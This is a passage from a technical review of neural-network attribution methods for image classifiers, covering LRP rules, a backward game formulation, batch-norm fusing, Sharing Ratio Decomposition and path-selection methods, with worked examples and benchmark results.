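The maps highlighted lane markings on road images and looked very similar to LRP maps. Each took 2.0 milliseconds on average, compared with 24.6 for LRP. Bojarski and colleagues compared the maps only by eye, noting that no standard measure existed. They ran LRP with ε = 100. If most pre-activations in their networks were well below 100, the epsilon rule itself weighted each path by roughly the product of its units' values, so some of the similarity would be expected.

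### Attribution as a game played backward

Ancona and colleagues describe gradient-based methods as modified gradients, but their account leaves out the alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) covers both the gradient and the alpha-beta rule with one construction, a two-player game that starts at the output and moves back toward the pixels. The paper builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's 2025 proof that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of such a game.

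The first version is the Stopping Game. A ReLU returns the larger of 0 and z, which is like a player's choice between stopping with nothing and continuing for a payoff of z. If the player continues, they receive the unit's bias and the game moves at random to one of the unit's inputs, with probability proportional to the size of its weight. Later payoffs are multiplied by the sum of those sizes to make up for the averaging. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. When the game reaches a pixel, the payoff is the pixel's value.

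In the running example, the output weights are 2 and −1. The game moves to the A pool with probability 2/3 or to the B pool with probability 1/3, and either move has a factor of 3. If it moves to the B pool, the opponent takes over. At a max pool, it moves to the largest entry. From the second A position, it moves to pixel 2 or pixel 3 with probability 1/2 each and a factor of 2. The trajectory to pixel 2 therefore has a total weight of 3 × 2/3 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, which is its path weight.

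Each pixel has two totals in the game, one for each player. A trajectory ends with the first player if it passes an even number of negative weights and with the opponent if it passes an odd number. The first player's totals for the four pixels are (0, 2, 2, 2) and the opponent's are (0, 0, 2, 0). The paper proves that their difference is the gradient, here (0, 2, 0, 2). The totals for pixel 3 show that two paths cancel, which is not visible in the gradient. The totals for pixel 4 show that its one path crosses two negative weights.

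The alpha-beta rule needs steps that depend on the units' values as well as on the weights, so the paper adds a second version, the Routing Game. The players now choose where to go. They earn more by moving toward larger contributions, but they also earn a reward for spreading their choices, with its strength set by the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the best strategy chooses each input in proportion to its contribution, and the difference between the two players' totals, times the output, equals the alpha-beta map. For α = 2 and β = 1, pixel 3 has a total of 1.6 for each player. Excitation Backprop is the special case without an opponent.

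At other temperatures, each input's share is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. The contributions of 3 and 2 at the second A position give shares of 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1, about 0.69 and 0.31 at τ = 0.5, and about 0.84 and 0.16 at τ = 0.25. As τ approaches 0, the largest contribution's share at each unit approaches 1. Higher temperatures spread the relevance more evenly. The units keep their values from the real forward pass, so changing τ changes only how the rule divides the relevance.

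Another setting, risk aversion, estimates how much each pre-activation would vary if the image were noisy, and subtracts a multiple of that variation from the pre-activation before determining whether the gate is open. This may close paths through units that a little noise could switch off.

### Does concentrating the paths help?

*Playing the Network Backward* tests these settings on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines them through attention. The game keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the given image.

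The test images came from 50 ImageNet classes and had pixel-accurate outlines of the objects. Every method with adjustable settings, including the older methods, was tuned on 50 validation images. The settings that ranked best on three measures of localisation were then tested once on 565 other images. The main measure, attribution localisation, is the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the object's outline.

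| Network | Routing Game | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.685 | 0.613 (epsilon rule) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.719 | 0.711 (gamma rule) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.711 | 0.644 (gamma rule) |

The exact alpha-beta map scored only 0.509 on ViT-B/16, so the gain comes from the new settings, mainly the temperature τ. Near the chosen configuration, raising τ from 0.3 to 1 lowered localisation from 0.723 to 0.461. The same settings also led on Pascal VOC, a different set of photographs, scoring 0.459 against 0.413 for the best older method. Only the older methods had a new search on that data, so overfitting to the first set of images is unlikely to explain the Routing Game's lead.

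A map scores well on localisation if it stays on the object, whether or not the network used the object. Other methods do better on the other measures. Pixel flipping replaces the pixels with the highest attribution first and tracks how fast the class score falls, so lower results are better. Over the first 20% of flips on ViT-B/16, the Routing Game scored 7.48, while AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers, scored 6.43. Choosing the game's settings for pixel flipping improved its result only to 6.78. LRP rules also did best at pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

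Concentrating the paths also made the maps less stable. The largest change in a map under small changes to the image was 0.166 for the exact alpha-beta rule and 0.729 for the settings with the best localisation. According to the paper, sharper routing can remove evidence outside the outline that the network did use. If a network recognises a dog by the book beside it, a lower temperature could hide that.

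### Same function, different map

The z⁺ rule treats positive and negative constants differently, so its map depends on how a network splits a constant between layers. In the running example, batch normalisation subtracts 2 from every A value. Suppose instead that the convolution has a bias of −3 and the normalisation adds 1. The network still computes the same function, so its gradient is the same for every image.

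At the second A position, the convolution now returns 5 − 3 = 2, and the normalisation adds a shift of 1 to give 3. Going backward, the relevance of 1 reaches the normalisation first. The convolution's 2 and the shift of 1 are both positive contributions, so the convolution receives 2/3 of the relevance and the shift receives 1/3. Pixel 2 then receives 3/5 of 2/3, or 0.4, and pixel 3 receives 2/5 of 2/3, or about 0.27. Before, they received 0.6 and 0.4.

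A more extreme split makes the loss larger. With −4.9 followed by +2.9, pixel 2 gets only 0.02. Under the basic rule, pixel 2 gets 6 in every case because the intermediate values cancel.

The simplest remedy is to pass the relevance through the normalisation unchanged. This restores the 0.6 and 0.4 here, but it fails if a channel has a negative scale. Inputs that raise the convolution's output then lower the unit's value, and z⁺ assigns relevance only to those inputs.

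Fusing the normalisation into the neighbouring convolution avoids both problems, since the two constants become one and the weights get the right signs. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared fusing with bypassing on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They judged by eye that fusing gave better maps for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, both approaches highlighted the whole centre of the image. They judged the maps by whether they marked the pixels a person would look at, which is weak evidence of what the network used.

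In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on four networks trained on ImageNet, using up to 640 images from each of 50 classes. Their term "canonization" means rewriting a network to remove troublesome layers without changing its function. The table gives the share of relevance inside the box around the object, before and after fusing. The last column is for a combination of the epsilon and z⁺ rules.

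| Network | Excitation Backprop | α = 2, β = 1 | Epsilon and z⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

Fusing helped in ten of the twelve cases. Pahde and colleagues attribute the alpha-beta rule's drop on EfficientNet-B0 to the rule's settings, but Excitation Backprop dropped by about as much on that network.

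They also blurred the regions with the highest relevance and recorded how far the class score fell. DenseNet-121 improved most, from 0.15 to 0.31 with Excitation Backprop. ResNet-18's results did not change for any of the three methods, so its fused maps lay more on the object but were no better at finding the regions that mattered to the score. On EfficientNet-B0, the alpha-beta rule got worse, falling from 0.29 to 0.20.

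DenseNet needs an extra step because its normalisation is followed by a ReLU and then a convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU. For channel B of the running example, the ReLU of 2x + 1 equals twice the larger of x and −0.5, plus 1. The doubling and the added 1 now come after the nonlinear step, so they can merge with the next convolution. However, a switched-off unit now has the value −0.5 instead of 0. The next layer's bias cancels this value's contribution in the forward pass, but a relevance rule can still give the unit a share.

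Fusing also changes which rule works best. Pahde and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of γ on VGG-13, with a separate value for each of four groups of layers, both with and without fusing. High values of γ in the earliest layers did well on every measure. But when they scored the maps by blurring, the best γ for those layers depended strongly on whether they had fused the network first.

Some normalisation layers cannot merge with a convolution because they compute their statistics from the current image. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extended LRP to an older layer of this kind. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales values by their current standard deviation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in treating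 that standard deviation as a constant. This makes the layer linear, so gradient times input can handle it.

Another option is to keep the shift out of the division. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which divides a network's output among several sensors, assigns the whole batch-normalisation shift to a separate bias term. In the path-sum identity, a bias path keeps the shift separate in the same way.

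Fusing cannot remove every difference between equivalent networks. Suppose channel A's convolution has a bias of +10, followed by a ReLU, and the next layer subtracts 12. Pixel values are never negative in the running example, so this additional ReLU is always on, and the network still computes the same output for every image. Fusing cannot merge the two constants because the ReLU is between them. At the second A position, the inner unit's value is now 3 + 2 + 10 = 15. Under z⁺, its bias receives two thirds of the relevance, while pixel 2 gets 0.2 and pixel 3 gets 0.13. Gradient times input still gives (0, 6, 0, 0).

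## Sharing Ratio Decomposition: paths between positions

The relevance rules covered so far divide credit among single units. Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which Han and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, divides it among positions. A path in SRD runs from a pixel through one position per layer. SRD treats all the channel values at a position as a single vector, called the position vector. In the running example, the three positions before the ReLU have the vectors (2, −3), (3, 3) and (0, 5).

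Han and colleagues chose vectors because they doubt that a single channel represents a single concept. Kim and colleagues add that a network can store more features than it has channels, so a feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of position vectors. This supports treating the channels together, but it doesn't determine how to measure one vector's share in another.

There are far fewer paths between positions than between units. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 8 × 10⁴³ paths from the pixels, counted as before. A position in the same layer has 9¹³ × 4⁴, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, because each 3 × 3 convolution connects a position to nine positions in its input, regardless of the number of channels.

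### From one position to the next

SRD decomposes the pre-activation vector vⱼ at position j into a sum of parts, one for each position i in the previous layer that feeds into j. Each part is an affine function of vᵢ, the vector at position i after the previous ReLU.

| Layer | Part of position j that comes from position i |
|---|---|
| Convolution | Wᵢⱼvᵢ + b × (length of vᵢ) / (sum of the lengths of all vectors in the patch) |
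| Average pooling over n positions | vᵢ/n |
| Max pooling | vᵢ, with 0 in every channel where another position has the maximum |
| Batch normalisation | The vector times the scale γ/σ of each channel, plus the shift |

Wᵢⱼ is the matrix of filter weights for one cell of the filter grid, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The formula gives longer vectors more of the bias b. This is a convention, because the network adds the same b whatever the patch contains. If every vector in the patch is zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

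For batch normalisation, Han and colleagues say only that they scale the vector and add the shift. If a convolution has already split the vector into parts, the shift must be split too, because adding all of it to each part would count it several times. Fusing the two layers splits the shift, since it then becomes part of b.

At the second position of the running example, pixel 2 has the value 3 and pixel 3 has the value 2. The fused filters turn them into (3, 6) and (2, −4). The shift is (−2, 1), of which pixel 2 gets three fifths and pixel 3 two fifths. The parts are therefore

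- pixel 2: (3, 6) + 0.6 × (−2, 1) = (1.8, 6.6)
- pixel 3: (2, −4) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (1.2, −3.6)

and they add up to (3, 3), the vector at that position.

If several affine layers, such as a max pool and a convolution, lie between two ReLUs, SRD composes their maps and sums the results over all positions in between. At a skip connection, the sum includes the vectors from both routes.

### The sharing ratio

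The sharing ratio of position i in position j is the inner product of the part with the whole, divided by the squared length of the whole:

μᵢⱼ = ⟨partᵢⱼ, vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖².

In the running example, this gives (1.8 × 3 + 6.6 × 3)/18 = 1.4 for pixel 2 and (1.2 × 3 − 3.6 × 3)/18 = −0.4 for pixel 3.

The ratios at a position add up to 1, provided its vector vⱼ is not zero. The parts sum to vⱼ and the inner product is linear, so the parts' inner products with vⱼ sum to ‖vⱼ‖², which is the denominator of each ratio.

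In their conference slides, Han and colleagues call the ratio a "projection proportion". It measures how far a part extends in the direction of the whole, as a fraction of the whole's length. The part of pixel 2 equals 1.4 × (3, 3) plus a perpendicular remainder of (−2.4, 2.4), and the part of pixel 3 equals −0.4 × (3, 3) plus (2.4, −2.4). The remainders sum to zero, and SRD drops them. A ratio is negative when the part points away from the whole. Because the ratios sum to 1, the others must then sum to more than 1, so a single ratio can exceed 1.

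Another way to write the formula makes the link to relevance propagation clearer. Each channel c has its own share, partᵢⱼ,c / vⱼ,c, and the sharing ratio is the average of these shares with weights proportional to the squares of the channel values:

μᵢⱼ = Σ over channels (vⱼ,c² / ‖vⱼ‖²) × (partᵢⱼ,c / vⱼ,c).

At the second position, pixel 2 has a share of 0.6 in channel A and 2.2 in channel B. Both channels have the value 3, so the ratio is the plain average, 1.4. With a single channel, the ratio is the part divided by the whole, which Han and colleagues identify with the basic rule of LRP. The match depends on the bias, which SRD always assigns to the inputs. The squared weights remove a weakness of the single-channel ratio. A channel whose contributions nearly cancel can have enormous shares, but its value is close to zero, so it gets very little weight. The ratios become large only if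 the whole vector is short compared with its parts.

The choice of weights still matters. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues point out that channel-wise relevance doesn't give a position a unique score. If one position has channel relevances (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4), summing the relevances ranks the second position higher, while summing their absolute values ranks the first higher. They present SRD as free of this problem because it defines the contribution directly for the whole vector. But SRD's inner product also combines channels in a particular way, and it depends on their scale.

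If we double filter A and its shift and halve its output weight, the ordinary path sum stays the same but the sharing ratios change. The vector at the second position becomes (6, 3), and channel A now has four times the weight of channel B in the average. The ratios change from 1.4 and −0.4 to 0.92 and 0.08, so pixel 3's share goes from negative to positive.

### Channels that the ReLU switches off

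SRD computes the ratios before the ReLU and passes the relevance through the ReLU unchanged. A channel that the ReLU will set to zero therefore counts in full. At the first position of the running example, the vector is (2, −3), and the ratios are −0.44 for pixel 1 and 1.44 for pixel 2. If only the active channel A were used, the ratios would be 0.25 and 0.75.

Han and colleagues include closed channels on purpose. They found that a network keeps much of its accuracy when it is given an empty image and the gates recorded from the real one, and they infer that an explanation should also credit whatever closed a gate. This is a fair argument for giving closed channels some weight, but squaring the values gives the most weight to the wrong ones. In the vector (2, −30), the closed channel would get more than 99% of the weight, although its gate is less likely than the other to flip after a small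 change to the image.

The paper's support for this choice is visual. Han and colleagues found that maps made with single channels looked very noisy, those made with vectors after the ReLU looked too sparse, and those made with vectors before the ReLU looked best.

### The sum over position paths

To get a map for a position, SRD starts with the pixels. The map of a pixel is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The map of any later position is the sum of the maps of the positions that feed it, each multiplied by its sharing ratio:

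map of j = Σᵢ μᵢⱼ × (map of i).

Substituting the formula into itself, layer by layer, turns this into a sum over paths. The value of pixel p in the map of a position is the sum, over all paths from p to that position, of the product of the sharing ratios along the path. If the positions of the last layer have the class weights cᵢ, the final map is

map(p) = Σᵢ cᵢ × Σ over paths from p to i (product of sharing ratios).

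Han and colleagues call the map of a single position its effective receptive field. Unlike the effective receptive field that Luo and colleagues measured with gradients, this one is specific to one image and uses the ratios.

The backward procedure begins with the class weights as the relevance of the last layer's positions. Each position passes its relevance to the positions that feed it, in proportion to the sharing ratios, until the relevance reaches the pixels. If M₁, M₂, …, M_L are the matrices of ratios between neighbouring layers and c is the row of class weights, the final map is the product c M_L … M₂M₁. The forward procedure multiplies from the right, starting with M₂M₁, and the backward procedure multiplies from the left, starting with cM_L. Matrix multiplication is associative, so both procedures give the same map. Han and colleagues prove this by writing out the nested sums and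 showing that both equal the path formula.

The running example can show this if we add a layer that copies the pooled values, so that (3, 5) is the next pre-activation vector. Through the max pool, the three positions supply the parts (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), which have ratios of 0, 9/34 ≈ 0.26 and 25/34 ≈ 0.74. Three paths have nonzero products:

- pixel 2 through the second position: 0.26 × 1.4 = 0.37
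- pixel 3 through the second position: 0.26 × (−0.4) = −0.11
- pixel 3 through the third position: 0.74 × 1 = 0.74

The map is (0, 0.37, 0.63, 0), which adds up to 1. The forward procedure combines the maps of the second and third positions, (0, 1.4, −0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The backward procedure splits a relevance of 1 into 0.26 and 0.74, then splits those. The forward procedure has to store a map for every position, while the backward one stores a single number for each. But the forward procedure also produces the maps of all the positions inside the network.

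Pixel 3 gets the most credit here, although its contributions to the logit y = 2A − B cancel. The map attributes the vector (3, 5) to the pixels without using the output weights.

The total of 1 can also hide a lot of cancellation between positive and negative ratios. At the second position, the absolute values of the ratios add up to 1.8. If they added up to 1.8 at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, the absolute values of all path products could add up to about 2,000.

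### Where the class comes in

The sharing ratios are the same for every class, so only the weights cᵢ at the end of the encoder, the part of the network before the final classifier, depend on the class. To compute each weight, Han and colleagues take the Grad-CAM score of position i, which is the weighted sum of its channel values before Grad-CAM's final ReLU. They then subtract the mean of that position's scores over all classes and replace negative results with zero.

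Suppose the running example had a second logit, y₂ = B, and the three positions after the ReLU were the encoder's output. The Grad-CAM scores of the positions are (1.33, 1, −1.67) for y and (0, 1, 1.67) for y₂, and their means across the two logits are (0.67, 1, 0). Subtracting the means and clipping negative values to zero gives class weights of (0.67, 0, 0) for y and (0, 0, 1.67) for y₂. The maps are therefore (−0.29, 0.96, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.67, 0).

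The entire map for y runs through the first position, which the max pool never selects. Grad-CAM's averaging, which SRD also uses, causes this. The second position supplies the value of 3 that raises y, but it gets no weight because its scores for the two classes happen to be equal. The map's total is the sum of the class weights, here 0.67, and has no fixed relation to the logit, which is 1.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, SRD gave clearly different maps for the two classes. The maps differ only because of the class weights, since a late position that counts for both classes has the same pixel map for both. The ratios can add detail within the cat or the dog, but that detail shows which pixels shaped the position vectors, whether or not those pixels raised the class score.

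### Results on ImageNet photographs

Han and colleagues compared SRD with 13 other methods on VGG16 and ResNet50, using 752 photographs from ImageNet-S50, which come with outlines of the objects. They scaled each map by its largest value, stretched it to 224 × 224 pixels and used five measures:

- The pointing game is the share of maps whose highest value lies on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels.
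- Attribution localisation is the share of the positive attribution that lies on the object.
- Sparseness is the Gini index of the map, which is high if a few pixels have most of the attribution.
- For fidelity, one sets 200 random pixels to 0 and records how far the logit drops. The measure is the correlation between these drops and the total attribution of the chosen pixels.
- Stability is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image when one adds a little random noise. Lower is better.

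Stopping the paths at different layers gave SRD maps at three resolutions. Each table cell gives the result for VGG16 and then for ResNet50. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each unit separately, so it also works at earlier layers.

| Method | Pointing game | Localisation | Sparseness | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, 224 × 224 | 0.925 / 0.953 | 0.561 / 0.576 | 0.788 / 0.724 | 0.069 / 0.082 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
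| SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.948 / 0.952 | 0.566 / 0.579 | 0.629 / 0.628 | 0.206 / 0.142 | 0.406 / 0.375 |
| SRD, 7 × 7 | 0.945 / 0.946 | 0.424 / 0.544 | 0.437 / 0.682 | 0.179 / 0.130 | 0.595 / 0.600 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | 0.865 / 0.941 | 0.435 / 0.423 | 0.401 / 0.349 | 0.199 / 0.135 | 0.423 / 0.486 |
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.945 / 0.946 | 0.431 / 0.424 | 0.466 / 0.411 | 0.175 / 0.128 | 0.583 / 0.757 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.892 / 0.871 | 0.480 / 0.498 | 0.711 / 0.741 | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.100 / 0.112 |
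| LRP, z⁺ rule | 0.855 / 0.543 | 0.456 / 0.332 | 0.535 / 0.572 | 0.098 / 0.012 | 0.182 / 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | 0.793 / 0.654 | 0.394 / 0.370 | 0.494 / 0.488 | 0.093 / 0.063 | 0.181 / 0.172 |

A version of SRD came first in eight of the ten comparisons, but not always the same one. The finest map, which uses paths all the way down to the pixels, had much lower fidelity than the 28 × 28 map, and on VGG16 it fell below the plain gradient. This is a poor result for a method meant to follow the model closely, because fidelity is the only one of the five measures that tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the score.

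The measure may partly explain the low score. It removes 0.4% of the pixels, scattered over the whole image, and the effect probably depends more on which regions lose pixels than on which exact pixels are removed, which would favour coarse maps. Most of the other full-resolution methods also scored below 0.1, and the highest correlation in the comparison was 0.206.

SRD leads in stability at full resolution by only 0.001, scoring 0.099 against 0.100 for Guided Backpropagation on VGG16 and 0.104 against 0.105 for the z⁺ rule on ResNet50. Sparse maps may also have an advantage on this measure, since most of their values are near zero and have little room to change.

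Kim and colleagues later tested how much of the localisation comes from the class weights by repeating the full-resolution measurements with the raw Grad-CAM scores, without subtracting the mean or removing negative values. Localisation fell from 0.561 to 0.490 on VGG16 and from 0.576 to 0.507 on ResNet50, barely above Guided Backpropagation. Subtracting the mean but keeping the negative values lowered it further, to 0.404 and 0.439. Fidelity hardly changed in either variant. Most of SRD's localisation advantage over Guided Backpropagation therefore comes from subtracting the mean and removing negative values, a step that does not depend on sharing ratios and could be added to other methods.

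The most distinctive practical benefit is that SRD does not require a ReLU. Han and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with six different activation functions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. SRD had the highest fidelity every time:

| Activation function | SRD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.078 | 0.064 (Guided Backpropagation) |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.065 | 0.031 (Score-CAM) |
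| ELU | 0.214 | 0.209 (FullGrad) |
| Swish | 0.194 | 0.171 (FullGrad) |
| GELU | 0.128 | 0.095 (FullGrad) |
| Tanh | 0.115 | 0.107 (FullGrad) |

The ratios describe only the affine step between one activation and the next, so they work the same way for all six functions.

### The manipulation test

Han and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change SRD's map without visibly changing the image. They took 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered the first image in each pair so that its map would resemble the second's while VGG16's logits stayed nearly the same. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. They then compared the maps from before and after the attack, using correlation and a structural similarity index.

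SRD kept the highest similarity on both measures, ahead of the plain gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the z⁺ rule. In one example, a goldfish disappeared from the other methods' maps but remained in SRD's.

For this test, Han and colleagues set all the class weights to 1, because the real weights come from a Grad-CAM score and they wanted to exclude the influence of other methods. This isolated the sharing ratios, but the attacked maps no longer explained any class. Every position in the last layer counted equally, and the map's total was the same for every image. An attacker of a real SRD map could also target the class weights, which depend on gradients, and the test does not measure how well those weights resist attack. The comparison is also uneven, because a map that depends less on the image is harder to change. The result is good evidence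 that the sharing ratios are hard to manipulate, but weaker evidence that the maps used in practice are.

### Later use by the same group

The follow-up work uses position vectors more than sharing ratios. *Decompose the model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) took one position vector per layer from each of 50,000 ImageNet images, sampling positions with larger contributions to the logit more often so that sky and grass would not dominate. It grouped similar vectors into clusters, used each cluster's centre as a "concept vector", and labelled it with the pixel maps of the vectors closest to it. In ResNet50, one cluster seemed to stand for a bird's chest and another for round heads.

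The paper uses a version of Integrated Gradients, rather than sharing ratios, to measure how one concept contributes to another in a later layer. A sharing ratio connects two positions and cannot separate several concepts within one position vector. The paper's claim that a position vector captures a single concept fits poorly with its method, which writes each vector as a combination of several concept vectors.

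Kim and colleagues (2026) build this into a larger framework and measure how well the concept vectors reproduce the original position vectors. In ResNet50, the error was 37% to 69% of the original vector's length, depending on the layer, so the concepts leave out a large part of what the position vectors contain. They present their results as plausible explanations and do not claim to formally identify causes. They also reprint the 2024 SRD benchmark scores unchanged, so those scores are not a replication.

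For vision transformers, the 2026 framework uses AttnLRP instead of SRD, although Han and colleagues had called extending SRD to other architectures straightforward. AttnLRP gives each channel a separate relevance. When Kim and colleagues need one score per position, they take the Euclidean norm of these relevances, which is one of the arbitrary ways of combining channels that they warn about in their appendix. For the relevances (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4), the norms are 1.41 and 0.57, while the sums are 0 and 0.8, so the two methods rank the positions in opposite order.

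## Explanations that keep only some of the paths

A full path sum mixes paths that raise the output with paths that lower it. In the running example, the paths through channel A give the map (0, 6, 4, 0), and those through channel B give (0, 0, −4, 0). The values for pixel 3 cancel when the two maps are added to get the full map, so only the separate maps show that the network uses pixel 3.

The full sum also merges different objects. If a photograph shows two dogs, both may contribute to the logit for "dog", and a single map covers both. Several methods therefore keep only some of the paths. One objection to these methods is that the network also used the paths they leave out.

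### Selecting units that favour one class

Lim and colleagues select hidden units layer by layer, starting at the output. For each unit, their algorithm multiplies the unit's value by its total path weight to each logit, counting only paths through units already selected in the layers above. The unit's importance compares these contributions across classes:

importance = exp(contribution to the chosen logit) / Σ over classes exp(contribution to that class's logit).

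The width is the largest number of units the algorithm may keep in one layer. The depth is the number of layers, counted from the top, in which it selects units. Below those layers, it keeps all open paths. To be kept, a selected unit must also have an importance above a threshold, which Lim and colleagues set to 1 divided by the number of classes. A unit that contributes equally to every logit has exactly this importance, so the algorithm drops it.

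A width of 1 gives a one-way path, and a larger width allows a multi-way path, which is a bundle of one-way paths.

Suppose the running example again has the second logit y₂ = B. The A pool contributes 6 to y and 0 to y₂, so its importance for y is 0.998. The B pool contributes −5 to y and 5 to y₂, so its importance for y is almost 0. The threshold is 0.5, so the algorithm keeps only A.

Because the importance compares classes, a selected unit doesn't have to raise the chosen logit. For example, a unit that contributes −1 to the chosen logit and −5 to the only other logit lowers both but has an importance of 0.98.

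### Two open paths that disagree

Lim and colleagues argue that selection makes an explanation more consistent, and they illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs:

u = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), y = ReLU(u − v + 2) − 1.

The sign of y determines the class. For the input (1, 4), u is 3, v is 1 and y is 3. The path through u contributes 3, the path through v contributes −1, and the remaining constants add 1. The algorithm keeps u, whose importance is 0.953, and drops v, whose importance is 0.269.

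According to Lim and colleagues, the full sum contains conflicting evidence because the path through v on its own would put the input in the negative class. The class claim is slightly off, since −1 plus the constant 1 is 0, which is exactly on the border between the classes. But the two paths' contributions do have opposite signs.

The full sum gives the inputs contributions of −2 and 0, while the selected path through u gives −1 and 4. They differ mainly on x₂, where each is partly right. Raising x₂ slightly leaves y at 3 because u and v grow by the same amount, which matches the full sum's 0 but not the selected path's 4. Lowering x₂ from 4 to 0 turns both units off and reduces y from 3 to 1. The selected path correctly gives x₂ a positive contribution, although 4 overstates the drop of 2.

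A selected map is therefore reasonable as a list of evidence for a class. But the network subtracted v when it computed the score, so a map that omits v is a poor account of that computation and makes it look more consistent than it was.

Lim and colleagues also found that the algorithm picks mostly the same units for most images of a class and quite different units for other classes, even for classes as similar as huskies and red foxes. They take this as further evidence of consistency, but some of that consistency follows from the selection rule. The weights from the last hidden layer to the logits are the same for every image, so a unit with a large weight to "husky" and small weights to the other classes will pass the threshold whenever it is active.

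### What the selected paths show on photographs

The main experiments used VGG-16, adapted to ten ImageNet classes. To separate the parts of an explanation, Lim and colleagues started a new path from each selected unit in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. For a photograph of two huskies, one path highlighted the left dog and another the right. The network misclassified a picture of a mantis as "prison", and the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the method produces such results.

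For a broader comparison, they used two tests. Insertion starts with an empty image, adds pixels from highest to lowest attribution, and measures the area under the curve of the network's performance, where higher is better. Deletion removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and lower is better. Each cell below gives the insertion score and then the deletion score. Blur Integrated Gradients replaces the fade from black with a gradual sharpening of a blurred image.

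| Method | VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-18, same classes | Small network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected paths | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.924 / 0.168 | 0.704 / 0.181 | 0.772 / 0.163 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 / 0.438 | 0.762 / 0.246 | 0.683 / 0.396 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
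| Plain gradient | 0.822 / 0.255 | 0.580 / 0.210 | 0.518 / 0.198 |

The selected paths came first on insertion every time but never on deletion. On VGG-16 their lead on insertion is small, and some of it could come from how the method's width and depth were set. Increasing the width, which is the number of units per layer, made the maps worse when the depth was small but improved them when the paths ran through all the layers.

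On CIFAR-10, the selected paths did worse on deletion than even the plain gradient. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the small images, in which the object fills much of the frame and the pixels around a deleted one can still influence the decision. Another possible reason is that insertion gives higher scores to maps that find evidence for the class, and evidence against it matters less.

### Separating the opposing paths instead of dropping them

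Ruiz and colleagues tested what happens when a method ignores negative evidence. Their method, Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, splits the path sum into a positive part, a negative part and a remainder that they call nuisance. It gives every hidden unit a mask value σ between 0 and 1. A path through units with mask values σ₁ to σ_L then sends

- the fraction σ₁ × … × σ_L of its contribution to the positive part
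- the fraction (1 − σ₁) × … × (1 − σ_L) to the negative part
- whatever is left to the nuisance part.

For example, a path through two units with mask values 0.9 and 0.2 sends 0.18 of its contribution to the positive part, 0.08 to the negative part and 0.74 to the nuisance part. With the bias paths included, the three parts always add up to the output.

The method learns the mask values separately for each image by minimising

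negative part − positive part + |nuisance part|.

In the running example, the minimum has a mask value of 1 at the second A position and 0 at the third B position. The positive part is 6, with the pixel map (0, 6, 4, 0), and the negative part is −5, with the pixel map (0, 0, −4, 0). There is no nuisance part because each path passes through only one ReLU. The method's final map is the sum of the positive and negative maps, which again equals gradient times input. The values at pixel 3 cancel in this sum, so the cancellation is visible only in the separate maps. In a deeper network, the final map also leaves out the nuisance part.

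Despite its name, the nuisance part can contain large contributions if they cancel, because the loss penalises only the part's total.

To see what each term of the loss adds, Ruiz and colleagues used photographs from Pascal VOC, many of which show several labelled objects. Besides insertion, they used a complementary test that adds the pixels with the lowest attribution first and records the probabilities of the other classes in the photograph. A high score means that the pixels counted against one class are evidence for another. The results for VGG-16 were:

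| Terms in the loss | Insertion | Complementary insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Positive part | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Positive and negative parts | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| All three parts | 0.57 | 0.16 |

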